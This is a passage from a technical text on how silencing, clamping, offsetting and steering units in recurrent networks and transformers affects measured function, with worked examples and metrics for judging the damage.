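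In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero in their main experiments, which they acknowledge is an arbitrary value for the model. They then repeated the experiments with a separate mean for each component at each token position, which is closer to a step mean. They took these means from altered versions of the test inputs. Across five transformers and six tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for large components (attention heads and whole feedforward blocks). For single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

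The conclusions held whether silenced neurons were set to zero or to position-specific means, but some of the numbers changed. With one way of selecting neurons, silencing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than silencing another task's neurons when the value was zero, and by 36.1 points more when it was the position-specific mean.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found similar drops in accuracy. Silencing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school math problems by 40.6% with zero and 36.3% with the mean, a difference well within the variation between samples. The value mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looked for backup heads, which take over when another head fails. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the damage from silencing each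 one alone scored 0.603 at identifying the backups with zero and 0.753 with the mean.

None of these networks is a recurrent network of the kind described here, so they can't show how zero and the mean compare when the error feeds into later steps. Even when zero and the mean give similar results, they could both mislead, because either can push a network into unfamiliar states. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern and also tests a counterfactual value, the unit's activity on a closely matched input. In a recurrent network, the value for a step of "the boy near the cars" could be the unit's activity at the same step of "the boys near the cars".

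### Learned values in an LSTM

Setting a unit's activity to zero may not turn it off. Suppose a unit that tracks grammatical number has an activity of 0.2 after a singular subject and 0.8 after a plural one. Zero would then signal a singular subject more strongly than any actual singular subject does. An experimenter who set the unit to zero would see the network fail on plural sentences but not on singular ones, and might wrongly conclude that the unit encodes only the plural.

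Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacements of this kind on a scale. If the unit's activity is $a$ on the current input and $a'$ on a matched input of the opposite kind, a replacement value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activity unchanged, 0 sets it midway between the two activities, and −1 switches it to the opposite one. In the example, setting the unit to zero gives a dose of about 1.67 in a singular sentence, which strengthens the signal, and −1.67 in a plural one, which more than reverses it. Ahmad and colleagues developed the scale for transformers, but the formula does not depend on the architecture.

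De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, made the same objection to zero and proposed learning the replacement values instead. They also wanted to find groups of units, since testing every combination takes far too long. They used the LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units, with 1,300 units in two layers, and replaced its hidden state with

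$$\hat h_t = (1 - m) \odot h_t + m \odot b$$

The mask $m$ has a 1 for each unit to be replaced and a 0 for every other unit, and $b$ holds the replacement values. Gradient descent can't adjust entries that are strictly 0 or 1, so De Cao and colleagues let the mask take random values in between during training and rounded it afterward. They trained $m$ and $b$ together to make the network predict the other form of the verb, singular instead of plural or the reverse. They limited the number of replaced units and penalized changes to the network's other predictions.

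Replacing five units only at the subject flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases. Replacing an average of 3.3 units at every step before the verb flipped it in 99.3% of cases, but disturbed the network's other predictions more (0.075 compared with 0.032 on a standard measure of divergence). This is what one would expect if each replacement affects later steps.

The every-step search found both number units again, units 776 and 988. It also found others that silencing one unit at a time had missed. These are the average values it learned for the two:

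| Unit | To make the verb singular | To make the verb plural |
|---|---|---|
| 776 | −1.00 | 0.52 |
| 988 | 0.19 | −1.00 |

Zero is closer to the plural value for unit 776 and to the singular value for unit 988. This doesn't prove that zero acts as a plural or singular signal, because these values were trained to change the verb, often together with other units. The unit's natural activities could be quite different.

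When the search covered only the subject, it selected neither unit for replacement. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units it selected there start a memory that other units, or the cell states, then hold. A search that covers only one step can therefore miss the units that hold the memory.

This method deliberately does what Li and Janson call spoofing. It shows that a few units can control the verb's number, but not that the network fails without them. To show that, the experimenter would have to train the replacement values to do as little damage as possible, as in optimal ablation.

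### The two-unit network with other values

ARC's hand-built network, which outputs the position of the smaller of two numbers, shows how a more faithful average can do worse. As before, $x_0$ and $x_1$ are independent standard Gaussians, and $m$ is the larger of $x_0$ and 0. Hold unit 2 at $c_1$ at the first step and at $c_2$ at the last. At the last step, unit 1 receives $x_1 - m + c_1$, so the final state is

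$$h_2 = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - m + c_1),\ c_2\big)$$

The network answers position 0 when the first entry is larger than the second. If $c_2$ is positive, this happens when

$$x_1 > m + (c_2 - c_1)$$

Only the difference between the two constants matters. If they are equal, they cancel, and the network outputs position 0 when $x_1 > m$, as it did when unit 2 was set to zero at the first step. So any positive constant used at both steps, including the unit's overall mean of about 0.482, gives the same 87.5%. A positive constant also avoids the ties that made the result for zero depend on a tie-breaking rule.

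Now use the correct mean for each step. At the first step, unit 2 holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$, whose mean is

$$\int_0^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. At the last step, it holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The difference of two independent standard Gaussians has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the mean is $\sqrt 2$ times as large, $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564$. The constants no longer cancel. Their difference is $d \approx 0.165$, and the network answers position 0 only when $x_1 > m + d$.

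Every error is now a case where $x_1$ is larger than $x_0$ but not larger than $m + d$. With $\Phi$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below a given value, the errors are:

- both numbers negative and $x_1$ the larger: $1/8$, or 12.5%
- $x_0$ negative and $x_1$ between 0 and $d$: $\tfrac12\big(\Phi(d) - \tfrac12\big)$, or about 3.3%
- $x_0$ positive and $x_1$ larger by no more than $d$: $\int_0^\infty \varphi(x)\,[\Phi(x+d) - \Phi(x)]\,dx$, or about 2.2%

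The errors add up to 18.0%, so accuracy falls to about 82%. Each mean is right for its own step, but the last one counts against position 0 more than the first counts for it, which biases every answer toward position 1. The best pair of constants differs in the opposite direction, with the first about 0.145 higher than the last, and gives 87.9% accuracy.

Replacing the unit at one step at a time separates the two effects. Ties again go to position 1:

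| Replacement for unit 2 | First step only | Last step only |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 87.5% | 100% |
| Mean for that step | 86.7% | 84.5% |
| Resampled value | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Best constant | 87.9% (at 0.145) | 100% (at zero) |

Under this tie rule, setting the unit to zero at the last step does no damage, so all of the damage from setting it to the mean is spoofing. The value 0.564 counts as evidence for position 1, so position 0 loses whenever $x_1$ is ahead by less than 0.564.

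The mean is the best constant, however, if we judge the network by the squared error in its scores. Li and Janson point out that the mean is optimal when the later computation is linear and the loss is the squared distance between outputs, and both conditions hold here. Using the mean instead of zero at the last step cuts the average squared error in each score from 1 to about 0.68. But the network's answer depends only on which score is higher, and the same change makes about 15 in every 100 answers wrong.

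## Constant offsets applied to units that fire again and again

All the replacements so far are forms of clamping, which substitutes another value for a unit's activity. A constant offset instead adds or subtracts the same amount at every step. If a unit's activity runs 0, 2, 0, 2, clamping it to zero gives 0, 0, 0, 0, while subtracting 1 gives −1, 1, −1, 1. Subtracting 1 makes the average zero but keeps the difference of 2 between steps, so the activity still carries as much information to other units as before.

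Subtracting a unit's mean from its activity removes its usual level but keeps its variation, whereas replacing its activity with the mean does the opposite. Subtraction therefore preserves the unit's information about the input unless a nonlinearity cuts off that variation.

Offsets are attractive because they are simple. Many are equivalent to changing a bias, so an experimenter can make the change once and then run the network as usual. However, a recurrent network applies the offset again at every step, and its effects can add up.

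### Where the offset enters

An experimenter can subtract the offset $d$ before the unit's nonlinearity, which makes it a constant inhibitory input. The activity becomes $f(a_t - d)$, where $a_t$ is the unit's summed input. This is equivalent to lowering the unit's bias by $d$. If a ReLU unit receives summed inputs of 0, 1 and 2, an offset of 1 changes its outputs from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0 and 1. An offset of 2 makes all three outputs zero, the same as clamping the unit to zero, but an input of 3 would still produce an output of 1.

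Strong constant inhibition turns a ReLU unit off, but it holds a tanh unit's output near −1, the bottom of its range. For example, if a tanh unit's summed input lies between −2 and 2, an offset of −5 keeps its output between −1 and −0.995. The output barely varies, but it may still have a strong effect on other units.

Subtracting the offset after the nonlinearity gives $f(a_t) - d$. The ReLU unit's outputs become −1, 0 and 1, and the first of these is a value that a ReLU unit never produces. Nothing cuts the variation off here. If $d$ is a vector with the offset in entry $k$ and zeros elsewhere, the next step receives

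$$W(h_t - d) = W h_t - W d$$

The last term is constant, so the offset has the same effect on the other units as lowering each unit $j$'s bias by $W_{jk}d_k$. Their inputs still vary with unit $k$ as much as before.

The third place is inside a memory, such as the cell state of an LSTM. Suppose the cell keeps a fraction $f$ of its value at each step and the offset comes off the cell itself. Let $s_t$ be the difference between the altered cell and the intact one. If everything else stays the same, the new content cancels out of the difference, leaving

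$$s_t = f s_{t-1} - d, \qquad s_0 = 0$$

The shift is $-d$ after one step, $-d(1+f)$ after two and $-d(1+f+f^2)$ after three. Summing the series gives

$$s_t = -d\,\frac{1-f^t}{1-f}$$

which approaches $-d/(1-f)$. The final shift is 10 times the offset when $f$ is 0.9 and 100 times when $f$ is 0.99. If $f$ is exactly 1, the shift is $-td$ and grows without limit. A longer memory also takes longer to reach its final shift. At 0.9 it gets halfway in about 7 steps, but at 0.99 it takes about 69, so an experimenter who checks after ten steps sees less than a tenth of the eventual effect.

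In a real LSTM, the forget gate changes from step to step. Consider an idealized number unit that stores "singular" as 1 and "plural" as −1, with its forget gate fully open across "near the cars". An offset of −0.4 at each of those three words moves the stored value from 1 to −0.2, which is on the plural side. When the forget gate closes at the next subject, it clears the accumulated shift along with the old content, and the shift starts to build again. An offset that is harmless in short sentences could therefore give the verb the wrong number in long ones.

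### A pulse every third step

A small memory shows why the obvious choices of offset fail. Let

$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + x_t$$

and let a unit send it a pulse of 1 at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on. Each pulse arrives before the last one has faded, so the memory builds up to a repeating cycle. At each pulse it peaks at $1/(1-0.9^3)$, or 3.69, and then it decays to 3.32 and 2.99 before the next one.

Now try to cancel the pulses by subtracting a constant from the memory:

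| Step | No offset | 1 subtracted once, at step 1 | 1 subtracted at every step | 1/3 subtracted at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pulse) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −1.90 | −0.09 |
| 4 (pulse) | 1.73 | 1.00 | −1.71 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.90 | −2.54 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 0.81 | −3.29 | −0.16 |
| Long run, at a pulse | 3.69 | 3.69 | −6.31 | 0.36 |
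| Long run, one step later | 3.32 | 3.32 | −6.68 | −0.01 |
| Long run, two steps later | 2.99 | 2.99 | −7.01 | −0.34 |

Subtracting 1 once cancels the first pulse and everything it would have left in the memory. It doesn't affect the second pulse, and the memory eventually reaches the same cycle as it would have without the subtraction.

Subtracting 1, the size of each pulse, at every step overcorrects because it removes a total of 3 for every pulse that arrives. The resulting shift approaches −10, almost three times the size of the peak it was meant to cancel, so the memory ends up strongly negative.

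Subtracting 1/3, the average input, brings the memory's average to zero. But the memory still swings from about 0.36 to −0.34, the same range of 0.70 as without the offset, and any unit that responds to positive values of the memory can still detect every pulse.

The match also depends on the firing rate. If the pulses come every second step, the memory's long-run average without an offset is 5, and the offset removes only 3.33 of it. If they come every sixth step, the average without an offset is 1.67, and the offset lowers it to −1.67. If they stop, the memory settles at −3.33 instead of 0. A unit that carries information usually fires more for some inputs than for others, so a constant calibrated on one set of inputs will be wrong for another.

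### The shift in a whole network

The same reasoning extends to a network with many units. In a linear network with a constant vector $d$ added at every step (with negative entries for subtraction),

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + d$$

the difference from the intact run obeys $s_t = W s_{t-1} + d$. It therefore equals $(I + W + \dots + W^{t-1})\,d$. If the network is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of $W$ is smaller than 1 in size and disturbances die out, this approaches

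$$s = (I - W)^{-1} d$$

With a single unit, this reduces to the earlier result for the memory. With many units, the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ of the inverse is the final shift in unit $j$ caused by an offset of 1 applied to unit $k$, including effects through every path in the network and its feedback loops.

This gives a way to calibrate an offset. To lower unit $k$'s average by $m$, the experimenter needs

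$$d_k = \frac{-m}{[(I-W)^{-1}]_{kk}}$$

Subtracting $m$ is correct only if that entry is 1. Even the correct offset fixes only unit $k$'s average, because it also shifts the units that $k$ influences.

Nonlinearities can keep a shift much smaller than the linear formula predicts. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, describe the behavior of Llama-3.1-70B with an approximate rule of this kind. Llama is a transformer, but each word it generates becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop. They tracked a coordinate $x_n$, the position of the hidden activity along a direction associated with repetitive text, and approximated its next value as

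$$x_{n+1} \approx a + b x_n - c x_n^3 + \kappa x_{n-1} + \text{noise}$$

The constant $a$ is a fixed offset, and the cubic term limits growth. Leave out the noise and the term in $x_{n-1}$, and take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$. Without the cubic term, the offset moves $x$ to 10. With $c = 0.1$, it moves $x$ only to 2. (These values are for illustration.)

Johnson and colleagues also applied offsets along this direction and four others while the model generated text. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature, the change in repetition correlated at 0.842 with the later change in $x_n$, but at only 0.199 with the immediate change. An offset's initial size can therefore be a poor guide to its eventual effect.

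*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes the closest test in a trained recurrent network. Subramani and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs on 50 million sentences, then froze the weights and looked for a constant vector that would make the network produce a chosen sentence. They added this vector to the previous hidden state and cell state at every step, partly because a single addition would fade sooner. In the largest model, with 1,024 units per layer, they found vectors that reproduced the chosen sentences almost perfectly. Vectors could even reproduce random strings of up to 28 tokens.

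Because the vector $z$ is added to the cell state before the forget gate acts, the cell's shift would approach $zf/(1-f)$ if the gates stayed fixed, or $9z$ when $f$ is 0.9. But $z$ also changes the hidden state and therefore the gates, so the actual shift can vary from step to step. The LSTM could produce a different word at each step under this constant push, which it couldn't do if the push held the network in one state.

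Subramani and colleagues optimized their vectors to produce sentences, not to cancel a unit. No published experiment seems to use a fixed offset to cancel a single unit in a trained simple recurrent network or LSTM and compare the result with clamping. The LSTM number units would be a good test case. If the offset accumulates in the cell, errors in the verb should become more common as more words separate the verb from its subject. Zeroing the cell at every step should produce a similar error rate at any distance.

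### When an offset acts backward

Feedback can reverse an offset's effect as well as change its size. In *Paradoxical Effects of External Modulation of Inhibitory Interneurons*, Tsodyks, Skaggs and colleagues (1997) modeled networks of excitatory cells, which raise the activity of the cells they connect to, and inhibitory cells, which lower it. They found that extra inhibition of the inhibitory cells could make them fire more.

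This happens in inhibition-stabilized networks, in which the excitatory cells excite one another so strongly that their activity would keep growing if inhibition stayed constant. *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* explains how. Taking input away from the inhibitory cells at first lowers their firing. The excitatory cells, now less inhibited, become much more active and send more excitation back to the inhibitory cells. If this feedback is strong enough, the inhibitory cells gain more input than they lost.

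A network with one excitatory unit, E, and one inhibitory unit, I, is enough to show this. Let E excite itself with weight 2 and I with weight 2, and let I inhibit E with weight 2.5 and itself with weight 1. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2.5 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - W)^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2.5 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An offset of −0.3 on the inhibitory unit raises E by 0.25 and I by 0.1. The inhibitory unit loses 0.3 from the offset and 0.1 from increased self-inhibition, but it gains 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 from E. An offset of +0.3 would lower its activity by 0.1.

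With these weights, the network settles only if each unit moves less than a third of the way to its new value at each step. If the units update fully, as in the standard simple recurrent network, their activity oscillates more and more widely. Weaker connections produce the same backward effect with full updates. Let E excite itself with weight 1.2, let E and I act on each other with weight 1, and let I inhibit itself with weight 0.5. With the same offset of −0.3, I is 0.3 below its original activity at the first step, 0.15 below it at the second and 0.075 above it at the third, and it settles about 0.086 above it. An experimenter who looked only at the first two steps would conclude that the offset had worked as intended.

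The strength of the excitatory population's self-excitation determines whether stimulating the inhibitory population raises or lowers that population's activity. *Control of Inhibition-Stabilized Oscillations in Wilson-Cowan Networks with Homeostatic Plasticity* reports a simulation in which stimulation lowered inhibitory activity when the self-excitation was 1.5 and raised it when the self-excitation was 0.5. The changes can also be large. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* describes a model in which excitatory cells fired about 5 times a second and inhibitory cells about 10. Removing all external input to the inhibitory cells drove both populations above 50 times a second.

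Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, tested the prediction that exciting all the inhibitory neurons would make them fire less. They used mice in which light excites every inhibitory neuron. To identify these neurons, they later used drugs to block the connections between cells and checked which cells the light still excited. Of the 167 neurons they recorded in the visual cortex, 56 were inhibitory by this test.

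With the connections intact, 91% of the inhibitory neurons fired less as the light was turned up from zero. They first fired slightly more, as the theory requires, but this lasted only about 13 milliseconds and added an average of 0.03 spikes per neuron. Their firing rose again under strong light, when the excitatory cells were so quiet that they no longer needed inhibition to stay stable. Strengthening an excitatory offset can therefore lower a unit's activity over one range and raise it over another. Sanzeni and colleagues also found evidence of inhibition stabilization in the areas for touch and movement.

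The proportion of units that receive the offset matters too. *Assessing the Role of Inhibition in Stabilizing Neocortical Networks Requires Large-Scale Perturbation* points out that experiments usually reach only part of the inhibitory population, whereas the simple prediction assumes that they reach all of it. The first set of weights shows why this matters. Suppose that I stands for a large group of inhibitory units, each of which receives the average activity of both groups, and that the offset of −0.3 reaches a proportion $p$ of them. The excitatory average rises by $0.25p$ and the inhibitory average by $0.1p$. The units that receive the offset change by

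$$2(0.25p) - 0.1p - 0.3 = 0.4p - 0.3$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. If the offset reaches 10% of the group, those units fall by 0.26 and the others rise by 0.04. In a large network with this kind of averaging, an offset on a single unit would lower that unit as intended.

Sanzeni and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one class of inhibitory neurons. Stimulating these neurons with light lowered their average firing rate in mice bred to make them light-sensitive, but not in mice that received the light-sensitive protein through a virus. Tissue measurements and their model both suggest that the results differed because the light affected a different number of the cells.

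Units in a trained recurrent network are usually not divided into excitatory and inhibitory ones, because the same unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights. The backward effect does not require the division, however. Wu and Miller (2026), in *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses*, give a condition for small offsets near a steady state:

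$$\frac{\delta r_k}{\delta g_k} = \gamma_k\,\frac{\det A_{\setminus k}}{\det A}, \qquad A = I - GW$$

$\delta g_k$ is the offset before the nonlinearity, and $\delta r_k$ is the final change in the unit's activity. The matrix $G$ holds the slope of each unit's nonlinearity, $\gamma_k$ is the slope for unit $k$, and $A_{\setminus k}$ is $A$ without that unit's row and column. In a stable network $\det A$ is positive, so the unit's activity moves in the opposite direction to the offset when $\det A_{\setminus k}$ is negative. With full updates, a negative $\det A_{\setminus k}$ means that the rest of the network, with unit $k$ held fixed, has an odd number of real eigenvalues above 1. The algebra applies to any unit, so an experimenter could check a trained network's weights before choosing an offset.

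A backward response is weaker evidence about the unit's own local circuit. Wu and Miller simulated two brain regions, neither of which needed inhibition to keep its own excitatory cells stable. After they connected the regions with excitatory links, stimulating one region's inhibitory cells lowered those cells' activity. Feedback through other regions can also abolish this effect in a region that does depend on inhibition.

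The evidence for backward effects comes from mathematical models and from brains. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether fixed offsets often act backward in networks trained on language or other tasks.

### Steering vectors added at every token

Experiments with constant offsets are much more common in transformers. Experimenters add a steering vector to a model's internal activity to change its behavior, for example to make it refuse harmful requests. The vector is a constant offset when they add it at every generated token. The accumulation formula doesn't apply directly, because a transformer doesn't pass a layer's activity at one token back into the same layer at the next. The change reaches later tokens only through attention in the layers above, or through the words the model generates.

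Constant steering can still go wrong over a long output. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, gives an example in which a model steered toward step-by-step reasoning repeated the word "Since". Xie's alternative is to reduce the strength as the output proceeds:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

Here $t$ counts generated tokens from zero, $\omega$ sets the rate of decay and $k$ its steepness. With $\omega = 1$ and $k = 3$, the second token receives an eighth of the initial push and the third a twenty-seventh. For math problems, Xie started at a strength of 400 or 600, depending on the model. The strength fell to about 1 after eight or nine tokens, so the push could start the reasoning and then mostly disappear.

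Xie kept the strength constant for instructions about format. The model has to write in lowercase at every token, and a constant vector raised compliance from 0% to 95.56% when the prompt did not ask for lowercase. A constant offset can therefore suit a requirement that applies at every token.

In tests of four models on five tasks, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering for only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less harm to the models' general abilities. This brief steering even influenced how models formatted a final answer after long reasoning. In one model, they also compared it with constant, linearly decaying, exponentially decaying and adaptive strengths. Some of these controlled the behavior more strongly in several settings, but none consistently improved both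 control and ability.

A strong push at one token can partly substitute for weak pushes at many. If an experimenter adds $\lambda r$ at a set of tokens $S$, Zhu and Zhu show that the best single push at token $j$ is roughly $\beta r$, with

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that a later token gives to token $i$. The sum resembles the one in a decaying memory, except that attention sets the weights instead of powers of $f$. The formula matches the output of one attention head while the other activity stays fixed, so it doesn't guarantee the same behavior.

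Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, concluded instead that little of the effect of steering carries over to the next step and that steering has to be repeated. Morise added a vector to layer 16 of Llama 3.1-8B at a single step while feeding the model a prepared text, then measured that layer's activity at the next step. The measurement covered four tokens, including the altered one, and this overlap accounted for most of the apparent effect.

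But when the text is fixed, a change to the output of layer 16 cannot reach layer 16 at the next token. It can reach only the layers above, and Morise reported no next-step measurement for those. Morise also let the steered model choose one word itself, and this too made little difference at the next step. That is better evidence of a small carry-over, though it covers only one word. Zhu and Zhu measured whole replies, in which an opening such as "Sorry" can influence everything that follows. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments whether the effect persists in the model's internal activity or in the text.

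Subramani's results in GPT-2 also suggest that adding a suitable vector once is enough. Adding the vector at one layer at every step reproduced the chosen sentences with a score of 100 out of 100, and adding it only at the first step scored 99.8. In a recurrent network, the effect of a single addition can persist in the state. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) added a vector once to the recurrent state of the language model RWKV, just before its reply, and the model told a story in French.

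The steering strength a model tolerates depends on more than the number of tokens steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a maximum strength of 3 when steering every token of the prompt and output, and 5 when steering only the prompt. When steering only the output, the maximum was 50 in Gemma and 80 in Llama, the same as when steering only the last prompt token. If the offsets simply added up over time, steering the whole output should have required a much lower maximum than steering one token.

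The direction of an offset also matters, because a strength that does little damage in one direction can make the output incoherent in another. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, added vectors of equal length to three layers of LLaMA-3-70B at every step. Three human raters scored the model's sentences at 8.45 out of 10 for coherence when the vector pointed toward joy, but at 2.43 when it pointed toward anger, which produced mostly garbled profanity.

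Even a successful offset may not put the model in a state it would reach by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the natural difference in activity between prompts that demonstrated a task correctly and prompts with shuffled answers. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors of natural length had little effect. The large vectors may have changed the answer by overwhelming later layers, in which case their effect would be weak evidence of what the original activity did.

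### Corrections that depend on the activity

A correction can avoid the problems in the pulse example by following the unit's activity. Subtracting a proportion $k$ of the activity at each step gives

$$h'_t = h_t - k h_t = (1-k)h_t$$

Subtracting a fraction $k$ of the unit's activity at each step reduces the variation along with the average. If the experimenter scales the pulses this way before they enter the memory, the memory's whole cycle shrinks by the same proportion, whatever the firing rate. Setting $k = 1$ is the same as clamping the unit to zero. The experimenter has to use the activity from the altered run, because it no longer matches a recording of the intact run after the first step.

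Another option is to apply a fixed offset only when the unit fires. Here that means subtracting 1 at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, which cancels every pulse, and the method still works if the firing rate changes. However, the pulse height must be known. If a pulse has height 2, subtracting 1 leaves half of it. The offset must also be applied on time. If the experimenter subtracts 1 a step late, the pulse has already decayed to 0.9, and the memory settles into a cycle of 0.70, −0.37 and −0.33. Subtracting 0.9 instead would remove what is left of the pulse, but the memory would still hold the pulse for one step.

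Some steering methods for language models adjust the offset in similar ways. *VERS* (2026) adds

$$\alpha\,\lVert h_t \rVert\, N$$

to the activity $h_t$, where $N$ is a direction of length 1. The push grows and shrinks with the overall size of the activity. In the smallest model, it applies only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning, starting at the 256th generated token. But $\lVert h_t \rVert$ measures all of the activity, so the push can be large even when the feature that the experimenter wants to change is absent.

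An edit that Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, apply to the Mamba models depends on that feature itself:

$$x' = x + (x^\top a)(b - a)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors that represent two concepts. The edit moves the component of $x$ along $a$ to $b$, so it does nothing if that component is zero. If $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal, repeating the edit right away changes nothing, whereas a fixed offset would move the state further each time.

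In an LSTM, a constant can also work if it acts on a gate. Subtracting 10 from the summed input of an input gate that would otherwise be at 0.99 lowers the gate to about 0.004, so almost no new content enters the cell, whatever its size or timing. But this blocks everything the unit would have stored, including content from sources other than the one being silenced. Subtracting 1 from the summed input of a forget gate at 0.99 lowers that gate to about 0.973, so after twenty steps the cell keeps 58% of its value instead of 82%.

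Clamping is the most reliable way to remove a unit's variation, because the clamped value does not drift when the clamp is applied repeatedly. In the pulse example, a memory clamped at zero stays at zero at any firing rate. Clamping the memory also erases any input it stores from other units. Removing only one unit's contribution requires clamping that unit before its activity enters the memory.

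In an inhibition-stabilized network, clamping can disrupt activity more than an offset does. Holding the inhibitory unit fixed, even at its usual value, removes the feedback that keeps the excitatory unit stable. In the network with full updates, E's weight to itself is 1.2, so any disturbance in E grows by 20% at each step while the inhibitory unit is clamped. A disturbance of 0.01 passes 1 after 26 steps, unless a nonlinearity limits it. Scaling down the inhibitory unit's activity leaves some of the feedback in place, and this network stays stable as long as the reduction is less than about 78%.

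## Measuring function before and after silencing

After choosing which units to silence and what value to replace their activations with, an experimenter must also choose how to measure the damage, and this choice can change the conclusion. In one LSTM, silencing a particular group of ten units did less harm than silencing ten random units when the test covered every word, but more harm when it covered only the last word of each sentence.

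### A before-and-after protocol

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the test sequences in advance, and keep them separate from those that helped to select the units.
2. Run the intact network on them from a fixed initial state and score its outputs.
3. Silence the units.
4. Run the network on the same sequences from the same initial state, with the same random numbers if it has noise or samples its outputs, and score it in the same way.
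5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with matched controls, such as random groups of equally many units from the same layer.

Selecting units on one set of sequences and testing them on another guards against chance results. If an experimenter picks the unit whose silencing did the most damage on certain sentences, part of that damage is probably due to chance, and the damage will shrink on new sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected their units with 500 sentence pairs and tested them on another 500.

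Scoring the intact and silenced networks on the same sequences makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the intact network gets 360 of 400 sentences right and the silenced one gets 348. If the two scores came from different sentences, this drop of 3 percentage points would be about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If both networks were scored on the same sentences, the experimenter can count the answers that changed. If 14 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the same drop is about 3 standard errors.

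### What output measures miss

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is the simplest measure, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore also counts flips, which are answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 10 answers in 100 become wrong and 10 others become right, accuracy stays the same but 20% of the answers have flipped. Accuracy also doesn't measure how close each decision was. In a choice between two answers, the probability of the right one can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing which answer the model picks.

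The relative probability of the right answer does register such a fall. It is

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + P(\text{wrong})}$$

and it suits tests with one right and one wrong continuation, such as the number-agreement tests of "greets" against "greet".

Perplexity measures how well a network predicts a whole text. If $p_t(w_t)$ is the probability it gives to the word that actually comes at step $t$, then over $T$ words

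$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(w_t)\Big)$$

A network that always gave the right word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50, and lower is better.

KL divergence needs no right answers. It measures how far the silenced network's probabilities have moved from the intact network's. If the intact network gives word $v$ a probability of $p(v)$ at some step, and the silenced network gives it $q(v)$, the divergence at that step is

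$$\sum_v p(v)\,\big[\log p(v) - \log q(v)\big]$$

The score for a whole text is the average over its steps.

These measures can disagree even about a single word. Suppose that only three words can follow "the boy near the cars", and that the text continues with "greets". The table gives the intact network's probabilities and those after three imaginary cuts:

| | greets | greet | and | Relative probability of "greets" | Perplexity on this word | KL from intact |
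|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Cut A | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6.67 | 0.83 |
| Cut B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 3.33 | 0.23 |
| Cut C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.31 |

Cut A looks harmless by relative probability, but the network now predicts "and". Only Cut B makes the wrong verb form more probable than the correct one, yet it has the smallest KL divergence of the three. Cut C improves the prediction, but KL divergence does not distinguish improvement from damage.

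Real models show the pattern of cut A. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested pruning on questions that language models could initially answer both freely and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the models often failed to produce the answer freely but still picked it from the list. This happened for half of the questions in Bengali.

Perplexity averages over all words, so it can hide damage that is severe but rare. If silencing a unit makes the correct word ten times less likely at one position in 100 and changes nothing else, perplexity rises by only 2.3%. A test limited to those positions would show the full tenfold drop.

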